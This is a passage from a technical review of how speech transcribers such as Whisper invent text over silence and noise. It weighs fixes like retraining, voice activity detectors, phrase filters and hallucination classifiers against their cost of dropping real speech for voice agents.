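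The retrained version cut the share of non-speech clips with text from 91.7 to 3.3 percent. But it also dropped 33 words per minute of speech, up from 1.6, which is roughly a fifth of what someone says at 150 words a minute. It returned an empty transcript for 8.0 percent of clean speech clips, 42.7 percent of those with loud noise and 38.7 percent of those with accented speakers. A voice agent with this transcriber would ignore some users far more often than others. Borodin and colleagues don't report these rates for the other versions, so we can't tell whether a simple bias would be fairer.

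To compare the versions, they combine the two errors in a cost index:

$$C_\kappa=\text{invented words per minute of non-speech}+\kappa\times\text{deleted words per minute of speech}$$

The weight κ is how much a deleted word per minute counts relative to an invented one. For the unmodified model, the index is 32.5 + 1 × 1.6 = 34.1 at a weight of 1 and 32.5 + 2 × 1.6 = 35.7 at a weight of 2. With a bias of 5, it is 10.1 + 1 × 17.6 = 27.7 and 10.1 + 2 × 17.6 = 45.3. The bias is therefore better at a weight of 1 but worse at a weight of 2, and the two indexes are equal at a weight of about 1.4.

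| Version of Whisper small | Invented words per minute | Deleted words per minute | Index, weight 1 | Index, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 32.5 | 1.6 | 34.1 | 35.7 |
| Bias of 5 | 10.1 | 17.6 | 27.7 | 45.3 |
| Bias of 6 | 6.4 | 34.6 | 41.0 | 75.8 |
| Retrained row | 4.3 | 33.0 | 37.3 | 70.4 |
| Graft | 35.4 | 17.4 | 52.8 | 70.1 |

The retrained version invents the fewest words but isn't the best version at any of the paper's weights, which range from 0.5 to 10. The graft invented more words per minute than the unmodified model, although it had removed all text from the non-speech clips in the earlier comparison. Either it fails on new recordings, or a few of its outputs are very long.

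The weight depends on how harmful each error is and on how much of the audio contains speech. If a share π of the audio is non-speech and a lost word is *r* times as harmful as an invented one, then

$$\kappa=r\,\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

With *r* = 4 and 60 percent non-speech, the weight is 2.7 and the unmodified model is better than the one with a bias of 5. With 90 percent non-speech, the weight is 0.44 and the model with the bias is better. The two are equally good at about 74 percent non-speech. So two developers who agree on the harm of each error could still need different versions, for instance if only one of them puts a speech detector in front of the transcriber.

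This comparison covers one small model and 600 clips, and Borodin and colleagues didn't estimate how much the ranking would vary with other clips. Larger models may lose less speech. In a separate test on 15 languages, with a row retrained on seven of them, the share of non-speech clips that produced text fell from 81.8 to 8.3 percent in large-v3 and from 77.6 to 5.8 percent in large-v3-turbo. In the median language, neither model returned an empty transcript for real speech, but Whisper medium did for 84.2 percent of speech clips.

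### Asking listeners about the costs

*RAS* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses listeners' judgements to decide how bad a missing word is compared with a wrong one. Its version of Whisper tiny can write a placeholder for words it can't make out, so it can abstain on part of a sentence and transcribe the rest. In 980 judgements, 42 people chose the more reliable of two transcripts, an ordinary one and one in which placeholders replaced the errors and a few correct words. The researchers fitted the penalty for a placeholder to these choices and got 0.51 per missing word, compared with 1 for a wrong word.

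Their score also gives 1 for a correct word. Guessing a word with a probability *q* of being right therefore scores 2*q* − 1 on average, and a placeholder scores −0.51, so guessing scores higher on average whenever *q* is above about 25 percent. That threshold is low for a voice agent that acts on what it receives. The listeners judged how reliable a transcript looked and had no reason to consider what software might do with it. Like WER, the score is undefined for non-speech.

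### Training on both answers

Zolkepli tested a Malay version of large-v3-turbo whose training data included a lot of non-speech audio. It wrote words for only 9.3 percent of the FSD50K clips, compared with 80.7 percent for the ordinary turbo model. But it correctly transcribed only 41.1 percent of spoken stock phrases like "thank you for watching", compared with 69.8 percent for the base model, and it returned nothing for 58.0 percent of clips with repeated speech. Some of this loss may come from the model's specialisation in Malay rather than from the non-speech audio.

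Zolkepli's remedy is to add recordings in which a synthetic voice speaks the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The model is then trained to write these phrases when they are spoken but not when the audio is only noise. Zolkepli trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included these recordings. Adding them lowered the rate of invented words on real audio without voices in 31 pairs and raised the share of correctly transcribed phrases in 32.

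The best model wrote words for 47.8 percent of the real non-speech clips, down from 99.9 percent for large-v3, and transcribed 82.7 percent of the phrases, up from 69.8 percent. Moving a threshold would normally reduce one error and increase the other, so this is the best evidence here of a method that makes a model better at telling speech from non-speech. The 47.8 percent rate is still high, though an earlier model had failed on these clips. The test phrases come from synthetic voices, so some of the gain could be due to familiarity with such voices.

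The *Xiaomi-CocktailASR-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem in a newer model, which transcribes one chosen speaker and should return nothing when that person is absent. According to the report, a model allowed to return nothing may do so while the chosen speaker is talking, so the developers gradually raise the share of examples without the chosen speaker during training.

Telling a speech language model to abstain doesn't avoid the trade-off either. *SURE-Voice* (2026) instructed three such models to answer "ABSTAIN" if the audio had no clear speech. Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni abstained too often on real speech, and Qwen-Audio-Chat mostly ignored the instruction.

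### What a paper has to report

A reduction in invented text is hard to judge without the false-silence rate for the same version of the model, measured on the kind of speech it will get in use. WER is a poor substitute for that rate. When Borodin and colleagues put a retrained end-token row into large-v3-turbo, its WER on recorded earnings calls improved slightly, from 13.8 to 13.4 percent, but the same model returned nothing for 27 of 100 clips of spontaneous speech from another collection. Noisy and accented speech need separate rates, because an average over mostly clean clips can hide how often the model drops them.

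The final result also has to be measured on new clips. If researchers choose a version by its WER on clean speech, they can pick one that far too often returns nothing for other kinds of speech. In one such case, large-v3 returned nothing for 62 of the 100 clips of spontaneous speech.

A paper also needs to report how the unmodified model does at a range of no-speech thresholds, since a new method should do better than a setting anyone can change. It has to state its counting rule and decoding settings too, because these can reverse a result. By default, Whisper is not allowed to output an end token first. Under that rule, one retrained version of Whisper tiny appeared to get worse, writing text for all non-speech clips, compared with 89 percent before retraining.

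## Detecting speech before transcription and filtering text after it

Retraining a transcriber to return nothing when no one is speaking usually makes it miss some real speech. A developer can instead use a voice activity detector (VAD) to keep most non-speech audio from reaching the model, or delete known hallucinations from its output. Both methods can still let invented text through or lose something the user said.

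### From frame scores to stretches of speech

A voice activity detector (VAD) divides audio into short slices called frames. WebRTC VAD, an older detector that is still common because it is tiny and fast, takes frames of 10, 20 or 30 milliseconds, according to The Gradient's *One Voice Detector to Rule Them All*. Silero VAD, a small neural network, needs at least 30 milliseconds of audio at a time and processes each piece in under a millisecond on an ordinary processor, according to Silero.

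A neural VAD outputs the probability that each frame contains speech. A few rules then turn these probabilities into stretches of speech. The simplest are a threshold, which a frame's probability has to reach, and a minimum duration, which removes any shorter run of frames.

In a made-up example with 32-millisecond frames, a caller says a quiet "yes". Its nine frames score 0.35, 0.45, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, because the vowel is clearer than the soft sounds around it. Later a door slams, and its frames score 0.6, 0.7, 0.55, 0.35, 0.3 and 0.1.

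| Threshold | Minimum duration | Quiet "yes" | Slammed door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 128 ms kept | 96 ms kept |
| 0.5 | 100 ms | 128 ms kept | dropped |
| 0.5 | 250 ms | dropped | dropped |
| 0.3 | 100 ms | 256 ms kept | 160 ms kept |
| 0.75 | 100 ms | dropped | dropped |

Only the settings in the second row get both sounds right, and only by a single frame. If the "yes" were a little quieter or the slam echoed a little longer, they would fail too. The minimum duration can't be much shorter either. In a post about an early version on Habr, a site for programmers, Silero's developers wrote that sounds shorter than 100 to 150 milliseconds cannot be confidently identified as speech.

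Even with those settings, the transcriber receives only the vowel of "yes" and might write another word. Padding adds some audio to both sides of each stretch of detected speech. With 64 milliseconds of padding, the transcriber also gets the "y" and most of the "s". But padding also brings back some of the surrounding noise and makes every false alarm longer. To pad the start of a stretch in live use, the software has to keep the most recent audio in memory, because it detects speech only after the speech has begun.

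Another setting is how long the scores must stay low before the VAD ends a stretch of speech. If this time is short, the VAD splits sentences at their pauses. If it is long, the pauses stay in the audio, along with any noise in them. Voice agents often use the same setting to decide when a speaker's turn is over.

Some systems use a higher threshold to start a stretch of speech and a lower one to continue it, which is called hysteresis. In the example, thresholds of 0.5 to start and 0.35 to continue keep 160 milliseconds of the "yes" instead of 128. But they also keep 128 milliseconds of the slam, which is now long enough to pass the 100-millisecond minimum. McKinnon, Khaki and colleagues (2026) found in *Window Size Versus Accuracy Experiments in Voice Activity Detectors* that hysteresis improved WebRTC VAD, and that Silero was significantly more accurate than either WebRTC VAD or a simple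 measure of loudness.

### How good the scores are

Changing the settings mostly exchanges one error for the other, so a detector also needs scores that separate speech from noise well. In *Window Size Matters*, Kumar, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured this separation for three detectors, using 7.1 hours of audiobook speech mixed with nine kinds of noise. With 30-millisecond frames, the AUROC was 0.920 for Silero, 0.917 for TEN VAD, another neural detector, and 0.759 for loudness, which would score a slammed door above a quiet "yes".

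A single accuracy figure can mislead. The F1 score combines missed speech and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect. About three quarters of the frames contained speech, so a detector that marked everything as speech would score 0.854. The loudness measure scored almost exactly the same at a threshold of 0.5, so at that setting it was no better than having no detector.

A threshold that works in one setup can fail in another. When Kumar and colleagues gave Silero 40-millisecond frames, which don't match its fixed input size, its AUROC fell to 0.803 and its F1 score to 0.283. Its scores still ranked speech above noise fairly well, but most fell below the fixed threshold of 0.5, so Silero missed most of the speech. The researchers suspect that the problem was how they cut the audio, not the detector. A developer who integrates a VAD carelessly could make the same mistake and lose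 most of what users say.

VAD developers also balance the two errors differently. *FireRedASR2S* (2026) reports that its detector, FireRedVAD, marked 2.69 percent of non-speech frames as speech and missed 3.62 percent of speech frames in a test covering 102 languages. Another detector, FunASR-VAD, missed very little speech but had far more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 2.69 percent, a detector would still send the transcriber about 97 seconds of audio from an hour without speech, though the rate on a particular phone line could be quite different.

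### Five remedies on the same recordings

Barański and colleagues compared a VAD with other remedies for Whisper large-v3. They chose speech that Whisper transcribed correctly and added noise before it, after it or on both sides. In a harder version, the noise also continued under the speech. For the VAD tests, they joined the stretches that the VAD marked as speech into one file and transcribed it.

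| Remedy | Detected hallucinations, separate noise | WER, separate noise | WER, noise also under speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% | 112.0% |
| Whisper's silence threshold, 20 seconds | 14.6% | 39.8% | 53.7% |
| WebRTC VAD | 12.5% | 68.3% | 75.4% |
| Silero VAD | 0.2% | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| Phrase filter with loop removal | 0.0% | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Silero VAD and phrase filter | 0.0% | 6.5% | 9.4% |

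The Silero speech detector was by far the best single remedy. WebRTC VAD, another detector, left more than half of the detected hallucinations in place. Removing noise from the audio with a separate model didn't help.

The phrase filter scored zero "detected" hallucinations because it removes the same things the researchers counted, which were loops and phrases on their list. It would have scored zero whatever other text Whisper invented. WER is the fairer measure, and by WER the filter alone was about half as good as Silero.

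Loops explain how 21.3 percent of the recordings could push WER above 100 percent. If all the errors came from those recordings, they would have about five wrong words for every word spoken. Loops probably also explain the filter's small extra gain after Silero. Only 0.2 percent of the recordings still had a detected hallucination, but cleaning them up lowered WER by 1.5 points, so a few of those transcripts must have been very long.

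Whisper had transcribed the original speech correctly, so the last 6.5 percent comes from the added noise or from the remedies themselves. Some of these errors could be hallucinations that aren't on the list, and others could be words that Silero cut off. Barański and colleagues don't separate inserted words from deleted ones, so we can't tell how much speech Silero removed.

### Cutting out speech or muting the gaps

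A developer can use VAD output to extract the speech and transcribe only that, or to replace everything else with silence and keep the recording at full length. Muting preserves the timing, but it can make hallucination worse.

Borodin and colleagues tried both with Whisper large-v3-turbo on 40 long recordings that had 38.7 minutes of gaps between stretches of speech.

| Method | Invented words per minute of gap | Deleted words | WER |
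|---|---|---|---|
| No VAD | 62.0 | 2.5% | 7.4% |
| Gaps muted | 81.2 | 2.2% | 16.0% |
| Speech cut out and transcribed separately | 4.7 | 0.3% | 4.5% |

Muting a gap leaves silence in Whisper's 30-second window, and Whisper also writes text over silence. Barański and colleagues detected hallucinations in 17.1 percent of recordings when they added silence to speech, compared with 21.1 percent when they added sounds.

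Cutting the audio removed most of the invented text and also reduced the number of deleted words. But the test was small, and the researchers had seen the recordings while developing their methods.

### How Silero can also fail on 39 percent of noise clips

Wang and colleagues cite a much worse result for Silero. They argue for changing Whisper itself because VADs let too much noise through. Their evidence is that Silero v5 is only 61 percent accurate on ESC-50, a collection of five-second recordings of everyday sounds. None of these clips should count as speech, so this would mean false alarms on 39 percent of them. They don't say who ran the test, which threshold was used, or how many speech frames a clip needed to count as speech.

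The figure is still compatible with the 0.2 percent in the comparison of remedies. One reason is that it counts whole clips. A five-second clip has about 156 frames of 32 milliseconds. If one frame is enough to mark the clip as speech, and each frame has an independent 0.32 percent chance of a false alarm, then the share of clips with at least one is

$$1-(1-0.0032)^{156}\approx 0.39$$

Real false alarms aren't independent, and they probably cluster in sounds that resemble a voice, such as laughter or a crying baby. But the calculation shows that a detector can classify nearly every frame correctly and still misclassify many clips. Requiring detected speech to last a minimum duration would remove the isolated errors.

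The two tests also measure different things. Wang and colleagues measure what the VAD marks as speech, while Barański and colleagues count hallucinations after transcription, in recordings where somebody speaks. If a little noise gets past the VAD in those recordings, it reaches Whisper joined to clear speech and is fairly harmless. Even without a VAD, one second of noise added to speech hardly ever led to a hallucination in their tests, whereas Whisper wrote text for about half of the one-second clips that contained only noise.

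A voice agent can easily end up in the second situation. If a door slams while the user is silent and the detector mistakes the sound for speech, the transcriber receives a short clip of pure noise. The 0.2 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent using Silero would receive invented text while the user is silent.

### An outside detector and Whisper's no-speech probability

Whisper already produces a no-speech probability, so an extra detector is worthwhile only if it does better. When Borodin and colleagues tested detectors on Whisper small and allowed each to reject at most 10 percent of the speech clips, the no-speech probability left text on 4.3 percent of the 630 non-speech clips. FireRedVAD left text on 1.3 percent, and a probe on the decoder's hidden state left text on none.

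This is weak evidence that FireRedVAD is better. The researchers had inspected these clips during development, and the gap between 1.3 and 4.3 percent is only about 19 clips. They recorded only that each detector stayed within the 10 percent limit, so one may have rejected much more speech than the other. They didn't run any of these detectors on their held-out clips, where the retrained model lost so much noisy and accented speech.

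The result does suggest that the 39 percent for ESC-50 isn't typical of every VAD. About eight non-speech clips still had text with FireRedVAD. Even if all of them were among the 150 clips from ESC-50, that would be about 5 percent of the 150. FireRedVAD may also have passed clips for which Whisper wrote nothing, but probably few, because Whisper small wrote text for all the ESC-50 clips when it had no detector.

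Whisper's no-speech probability requires no extra computation, but it is available only after the encoder has processed the audio, and many other transcribers don't have one. A VAD works with any transcriber and avoids the computation of transcribing silence. A developer can use both, but each will then reject some speech that the other would have kept.

### Why a phrase filter can't remove "thank you"

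Barański and colleagues built their filter from the text that Whisper had written over non-speech. They listed the outputs that had appeared more than four times and were unlikely in ordinary English, meaning that a separate language model assigned them a log-probability below −10. The filter first removes repetitions from the transcript, then deletes any listed phrases.

The rule puts "thanks for watching" on the list because its log-probability is −13.32, but leaves off "thank you", at −9.22, along with "okay", "bye", "so" and "I'm sorry". "Meow", at −9.89, narrowly misses the cut-off. The rule leaves off 11 of the 15 most common outputs. Those 11 make up 39 percent of all the hallucinations the researchers collected, and "thank you" alone makes up a quarter.

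The researchers left these phrases off the list because people say them all the time. Suppose that in 1,000 calls, users say only "thank you" in 300 turns, and the transcriber invents it in another 100. Deleting the phrase every time would remove the 100 false turns but also the 300 real ones, and keeping it would leave all 400. No list of phrases can do better, because the real and invented turns have the same text and differ only in the audio or the conversation around them. The same is true of "yes" and "okay", where a wrong guess could confirm or cancel an order.

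Using a different transcriber doesn't solve this. In *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked the hallucinations of four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models on recordings of earnings calls. All seven hallucinated "thank you", "okay" and "yeah", and all but one hallucinated "yes".

A filter works better for phrases that users rarely say. Nobody calling a clinic is likely to say "subtitles by the Amara.org community", so deleting it will rarely remove real speech. Developers can adapt the list to their own calls, as Barański and colleagues suggest. Deleting phrases inside longer sentences is riskier. If a user says "thanks for watching the kids", a filter that simply matches text would leave only "the kids". Removing a phrase only when it is the whole transcript avoids this but misses hallucinations attached to real speech. Wang and colleagues also object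 that text filters may remove things people really said.

A filter is safer if it checks the audio before deleting anything. Barański and colleagues use forced alignment, in which a second model finds the best place in the recording for each sound of a phrase. If the sounds fit poorly, or some would have to be unnaturally long or short, the phrase is probably invented. In principle this could separate a spoken "thank you" from an invented one, but it takes extra computation, and their published comparison doesn't show how well it works on short replies.

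### Detecting hallucinations from the decoder's state

Another option is to let the transcriber finish, then use its hidden states to estimate whether the text is invented. In *HALAS*, Barański and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the decoder's states after Whisper large-v3 had written the end token. The best version used three of the decoder's layers.

The classifier flagged 58.5 percent of the transcripts that contained hallucinations, and 53.9 percent of its flags were correct. If a voice agent discarded every flagged transcript, nearly half of the discarded transcripts would contain no hallucination. On the earlier recordings with added noise, the classifier flagged 73.3 percent of the transcripts that contained hallucinations, and 81.6 percent of its flags were correct.

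These results are far worse than those of the probe that left no text on Borodin and colleagues' non-speech clips, but this task is harder. The earnings calls always contain speech, so the classifier has to find invented words next to real ones. The researchers also picked segments on which the seven models disagreed. They tested only clips longer than a second with at least three spoken words, so the test doesn't cover a silent user or a one-word "yes".

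### Televisions and bystanders

An ordinary VAD detects speech no matter who is speaking, so it lets through speech from a television or a bystander, and a phrase filter won't remove those words from the transcript.

Other voices also make it harder to detect the user's own speech. Kumar and colleagues mixed recordings of people reading aloud with babble, the sound of many people talking at once. When the babble was about three times as powerful as the reader's voice, TEN VAD had an AUROC of 0.509, which is close to chance. Its AUROC reached 0.916 only when the reader's voice was 100 times as powerful as the babble.

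Yang, Huzaifah and colleagues trained a detector to mark only the main speaker's voice as speech (*Foreground Voice Activity Detection*, 2026). They mixed other voices into the training recordings, made those voices sound distant, and did not label them as speech. They measured how often detectors reported speech while the main speaker was silent and someone else was talking. With the loudest background voice, ordinary detectors did so more than 80 percent of the time, and the new one at most 40 percent. On recordings from real rooms with babble in the background, the rate was 27 percent for Silero and 12 percent for the new detector, but the new detector also missed somewhat more of the main speaker's words.

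The same network trained in the usual way behaved like an ordinary VAD, so the improvement came mainly from the training data. Developers could probably improve other detectors the same way.

But the detector still has to identify the user. Yang and colleagues define the main speaker as the person who speaks most over a stretch of audio, not the loudest person at a given moment. This definition suits a caller in a noisy restaurant, but a quiet user who says "yes" once and then listens while people on television talk for a minute may not count as the main speaker. Their training data included some clips with only distant speech, labelled as non-speech, but both of their benchmarks for background voices use recordings that include a main speaker.

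## What a newer transcriber changes and what it leaves

Besides adding filters and detectors, a developer can replace the transcriber itself. A newer one may be larger, have a different architecture, or have been trained specifically not to invent text. These changes have very different effects on what a model outputs for non-speech audio, and a lower WER doesn't indicate which models will output nothing.

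### Larger Whisper models

Borodin and colleagues ran six Whisper models on the same 630 non-speech clips. The table splits these into 80 clips of artificial silence or room tone and 550 clips of noise, everyday sounds and music. The last column comes from a separate test in 15 languages.

| Whisper model | WER, clean read speech | Text on silence and room tone | Text on noise, sounds and music | Text on non-speech, 15 languages |
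|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 7.54% | 100% | 94% | 71.8% |
| base | 5.04% | 100% | 100% | 92.3% |
| small | 3.44% | 75% | 99% | 79.0% |
| medium | 2.88% | 0% | 99% | 75.0% |
| large-v3-turbo | 2.16% | 34% | 80% | 77.6% |
| large-v3 | 2.02% | 25% | 85% | 81.8% |

WER falls at every step down the table, but none of the other columns falls steadily. Over all 630 clips, medium wrote text less often than small (86.8 against 96.2 percent), but the whole improvement came from the silence and room tone. On the other 550 clips, both models wrote text almost every time, and tiny did so slightly less often than either. In the 15-language test, tiny had the lowest rate of all six models.

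Large-v3 and large-v3-turbo did better on noise, sounds and music, but they still wrote text for at least four clips in five. Size may not be the reason for the improvement, because OpenAI also trained these two on different data from the smaller models. Turbo's overall rate of invented text was only slightly lower than large-v3's, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap, although turbo's much smaller decoder might be expected to reduce invented sentences.

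The language setting can matter more than the size of the model. Whisper small wrote text for 18 percent of non-speech clips when the language was set to French, 63 percent when it was set to English, and 100 percent when it was set to Russian, Japanese, Chinese or Arabic. A developer who tests a new model only in English could therefore badly misjudge how it behaves for users of other languages.

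Distil-Whisper, a smaller version of Whisper, hallucinated less than the original on long recordings, according to a finding by its developers that Wang and colleagues cite. The developers trained it on machine-made transcripts and used WER to keep only the best ones, so cleaner training data may have mattered more than size.

### CTC models and transducers

Changing the architecture can help far more. Whisper large-v3 wrote text for nearly every clip of city sounds in UrbanSound8K, while Wang and colleagues found that the CTC model did so for 13.52 percent. Borodin and colleagues tested a CTC model on 150 clips from the same collection, and it wrote text for 7 percent. They had left out street music and children playing, which may contain words, so their clips were probably easier.

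Their results for other models and sounds show how uneven the benefit is:

| Model | Type | Silence and room tone | Everyday sounds | City sounds | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformer-RNN-T | transducer | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Conformer-CTC | CTC | 0% | 15% | 7% | 13% |
| wav2vec2-large | CTC | 0% | 23% | 4% | 21% |
| Emformer-RNN-T | transducer | 0% | 23% | 5% | 83% |
| HuBERT-large | CTC | 0% | 82% | 35% | 100% |
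| Canary-1B | encoder-decoder | 100% | 89% | 97% | 19% |
| OWSM v3.1 | encoder-decoder | 89% | 92% | 93% | 99% |
| Whisper large-v3 | encoder-decoder | 25% | 60% | 97% | 97% |

All seven CTC models and transducers in the study wrote nothing for every clip of artificial silence and room tone, which fits the idea that they learn when to write nothing from slices of audio as well as whole clips. But HuBERT-large wrote text for all 100 clips of instrumental music, and Emformer-RNN-T for 83 of them. Canary-1B wrote text for every silent clip but for only 19 percent of the music. So for a phone line that plays hold music, Canary-1B would be better than Emformer-RNN-T, despite its much higher overall rate of writing text when there is no speech.

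Two CTC models with similar WERs can also differ a lot in how often they write text over non-speech. Wav2vec2-large and HuBERT-large have WERs of 1.73 and 1.97 percent on clean speech, but they wrote text for 14.4 and 61.4 percent of all the non-speech clips. After Borodin and colleagues trained both further on a mixture of speech and non-speech, these rates fell to 0.8 and 0.5 percent. On the speech used for this comparison, the WER of wav2vec2-large stayed at 2.30 percent, while that of HuBERT-large rose from 2.24 to 4.66 percent. Borodin and colleagues don't report how much noisy or accented speech the two models missed after this training.

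When CTC models and transducers write text over non-speech, it is usually a fragment, not a sentence. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for fluent inventions in transcripts of speech instead. They ran a CTC model and a transducer on 10,058 recordings, most of them degraded by things like echo, distortion or bursts of noise. A simple rule flagged transcripts, nearly always because they shared no run of four words with the correct text. A single wrong word in a short sentence can trigger that rule, so a language model then judged whether each flagged transcript was fluent and largely off-topic. It judged that 1 of the 185 flagged transcripts from the CTC model and 8 of the 116 from the transducer were both.

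The judge also checked 700 transcripts from each model that the rule had not flagged, and found two more cases from the transducer and none from the CTC model. Scaling this up to the full set would bring the transducer's total to about 36 transcripts, or roughly 0.4 percent, though an estimate based on two cases is very uncertain. One transcript turned a sentence about birds that look like a dinosaur into one about a woman who looks like "a diamond sword". Most of the researchers work at Smallest AI, a speech company. All the recordings contain speech, so the result is only indirect evidence about silence.

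In another experiment, Sayed and colleagues bypassed the last block of each encoder, which broke the link between the audio and the text. The CTC model then mostly wrote garbled strings such as "yeah qra lack deonateed air", and the transducer nearly always repeated itself. Neither model produced a fluent false sentence in the sample the researchers classified. This suggests that these models haven't learned enough about language to write a convincing sentence without the audio. A developer can spot garbled text more easily than "Thanks for watching", but a stray "yes" or "no" would still be a problem for a voice agent.

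### Encoder-decoder models from other developers

Neither Canary-1B nor OWSM v3.1 is a version of Whisper, but both wrote text for most of the non-speech clips, so the failure isn't specific to OpenAI's models. Canary-1B is the more informative of the two because Nvidia trained it without web-scale data, while OWSM follows Whisper's design. Web subtitles may explain Whisper's stock phrases, but a model probably doesn't need to be trained on them to write text over silence.

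The failure has persisted even as WER has improved. Cohere Transcribe, from March 2026, led the Open ASR Leaderboard's main English test, but Cohere warns in the model card that it also tends to transcribe non-speech sounds. Cohere suggests using a voice activity detector or a noise gate, which blocks audio below a set loudness. A noise gate would block a faint hum but let through louder noises, such as a door slamming.

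Cohere put more than 90 percent of the model's two billion parameters in the encoder and kept the decoder small for speed. If large decoders were the main cause of invented text, this model should invent less of it. The warning doesn't include a rate, so we can't tell whether the model invents text as often as Whisper does. Human judges preferred its transcripts to those of competing models, and avoiding hallucinations was one of the criteria. But they compared overall quality, so their preference is weak evidence of how the model handles a silent caller.

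### OpenAI's claimed reductions

A model trained to avoid this failure should improve the most. OpenAI optimised the December 2025 version of gpt-4o-mini-transcribe for short utterances and noisy backgrounds. OpenAI's *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) claims that this version produced about 90 percent fewer hallucinations than "Whisper v2" and about 70 percent fewer than earlier GPT-4o transcribers. The test used real background noise and audio in which people spoke at varying intervals, including silence.

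Suppose Whisper v2 produced 100 hallucinations on this test. The new model would produce about 10. If that is 70 percent fewer than the earlier GPT-4o transcribers, they produced

$$\frac{10}{1-0.7}\approx 33$$

The earlier GPT-4o models had therefore already cut hallucinations by about two thirds, from a baseline of 100 to 33, and the December version cut them to 10.

The test is internal, and the text of the post gives no absolute rate. The same percentages are compatible with very different products. If each hallucination affects a separate clip, the possibilities include these:

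| Whisper v2 | Earlier GPT-4o transcribers | December 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of clips | 30% | 9% |
| 40% of clips | 13% | 4% |
| 5% of clips | 1.7% | 0.5% |

A voice agent that sent the model 20 short noises per call would receive invented text about twice per call at a 9 percent rate, and about once in ten calls at 0.5 percent.

The claimed 90 percent reduction is relative to "Whisper v2", presumably large-v2, which hallucinated on nearly twice as many clips as large-v3 in one independent test on difficult speech. If the same were true on OpenAI's test, the reduction relative to large-v3 would be about 82 percent.

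Salama also reports lower WERs on two standard speech collections, which makes it unlikely that the model returns nothing most of the time. But the post's text doesn't say how often the model returns nothing for quiet, accented or one-word replies. A model that rarely invents words can still drop a lot of real speech, as the Malay version of Whisper that Zolkepli tested did. Salama recommends that developers rerun their most important test cases when they switch, and those should include short real answers as well as silence.

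### Models released in 2026

OpenAI has since released other transcribers, and its December percentages may not apply to them. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) presents GPT-Transcribe for recorded files and GPT-Live-Transcribe for live audio. OpenAI's *Realtime transcription* now recommends starting with GPT-Live-Transcribe for live use.

OpenAI's *GPT-Realtime-Whisper* describes another model for live audio, which lets developers trade speed against accuracy. Despite its name, the model may have little in common with the open Whisper models. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a summary of the launch, OpenAI has not disclosed the model's architecture or training data, so we can't predict from its design how it handles silence.

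According to *Client Secrets*, part of OpenAI's technical documentation, transcription sessions with GPT-Realtime-Whisper do not support the company's built-in voice activity detection. Unless the developer adds a separate detector, the model also receives the audio between the user's turns, so its behaviour during silence could matter more than usual.

Digital Trends reports that Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe has a WER of 4 percent on live audio and 2.6 percent on recordings, but gives no error rate for silence. The model removes filler words such as "um", and if a speaker changes "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" mid-sentence, it keeps only the correction. Removing fillers could also delete some that the model invented. But because the model also edits real speech, testers can't assume that every difference between the transcript and the spoken words is an error.

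Qwen3-ASR, a transcriber built on a large language model, has a WER of 5.76 percent on the English leaderboard, which is lower than Whisper large-v3's. Its hallucination rate on the noise recordings in *Whisper-Aware LLM* is between 25 and 30 percent. Most rates for Whisper are much higher, though they come from other recordings. Qwen3-ASR's rate is still too high for a transcriber that receives every noise a user makes.

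### Seven models on difficult speech

*HALAS* independently compares seven transcribers on speech, but no such comparison exists for silence. Barański and colleagues ran the transcribers on 57,390 short segments of earnings calls and selected 3,611 for human annotation. Two annotators listened to each selected segment and marked any text that matched nothing in the audio, and a third settled disagreements.

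| Model | Type | Clips with hallucinations | WER | Share from the model's ten commonest phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | encoder-decoder | 43.8% | 74.2% | 53% |
| Whisper large-v3 | encoder-decoder | 23.8% | 31.5% | 59% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | encoder-decoder | 29.4% | 37.3% | 66% |
| CrisperWhisper | encoder-decoder | 21.4% | 41.1% | 48% |
| Canary-1B | encoder-decoder | 33.6% | 48.5% | 44% |
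| Canary-1B-Flash | encoder-decoder | 30.4% | 110.5% | 34% |
| Parakeet-TDT | transducer | 33.7% | 42.9% | 83% |

These rates don't apply to ordinary earnings calls, because the researchers picked the segments on which the models disagreed most, taking disagreement as a sign of difficult audio, and removed every segment without speech. The annotators found hallucinations by large-v3 in 858 segments, or 1.5 percent of the whole collection. The true rate is at least that high, because the segments they didn't check may contain more.

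Selecting segments where the models disagreed may also have left out some hallucinations. If all seven models wrote "thank you" over the same noise, the segment would probably not be selected. This could have happened fairly often, because four of the seven are versions of Whisper and tend to hallucinate the same phrases.

CrisperWhisper provides the best evidence about targeted training in this comparison. Its developers trained large-v2 further, partly on noise with empty transcripts. It hallucinated about half as often as large-v2, but the developers also changed the model in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise recordings. CrisperWhisper still hallucinated on about a fifth of the segments, and large-v3, which is not specifically trained against the problem, had a rate almost as low.

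Parakeet-TDT did no better than Canary-1B here, although transducers hallucinated much less often than Canary-1B on non-speech. This result also seems to conflict with the finding that a transducer rarely wrote fluent false sentences. The main reason is probably that the studies defined hallucination differently. Sayed and colleagues counted only fluent text that was largely off-topic, while the annotators for *HALAS* also marked a single invented "okay". Parakeet-TDT's hallucinations were mostly of this kind, and ten phrases made up 83 percent of them.

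A language model rated how badly each hallucination changed the meaning. It rated more than 38 percent of the hallucinations from large-v2 and the two Canary models as severe. Parakeet-TDT, CrisperWhisper and large-v3 mostly added minor words, but over a quarter of their hallucinations were rated severe. A rating made without the rest of the conversation, though, can underestimate how much a short phrase such as "yes" changes the meaning.

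### Speech language models on silent clips

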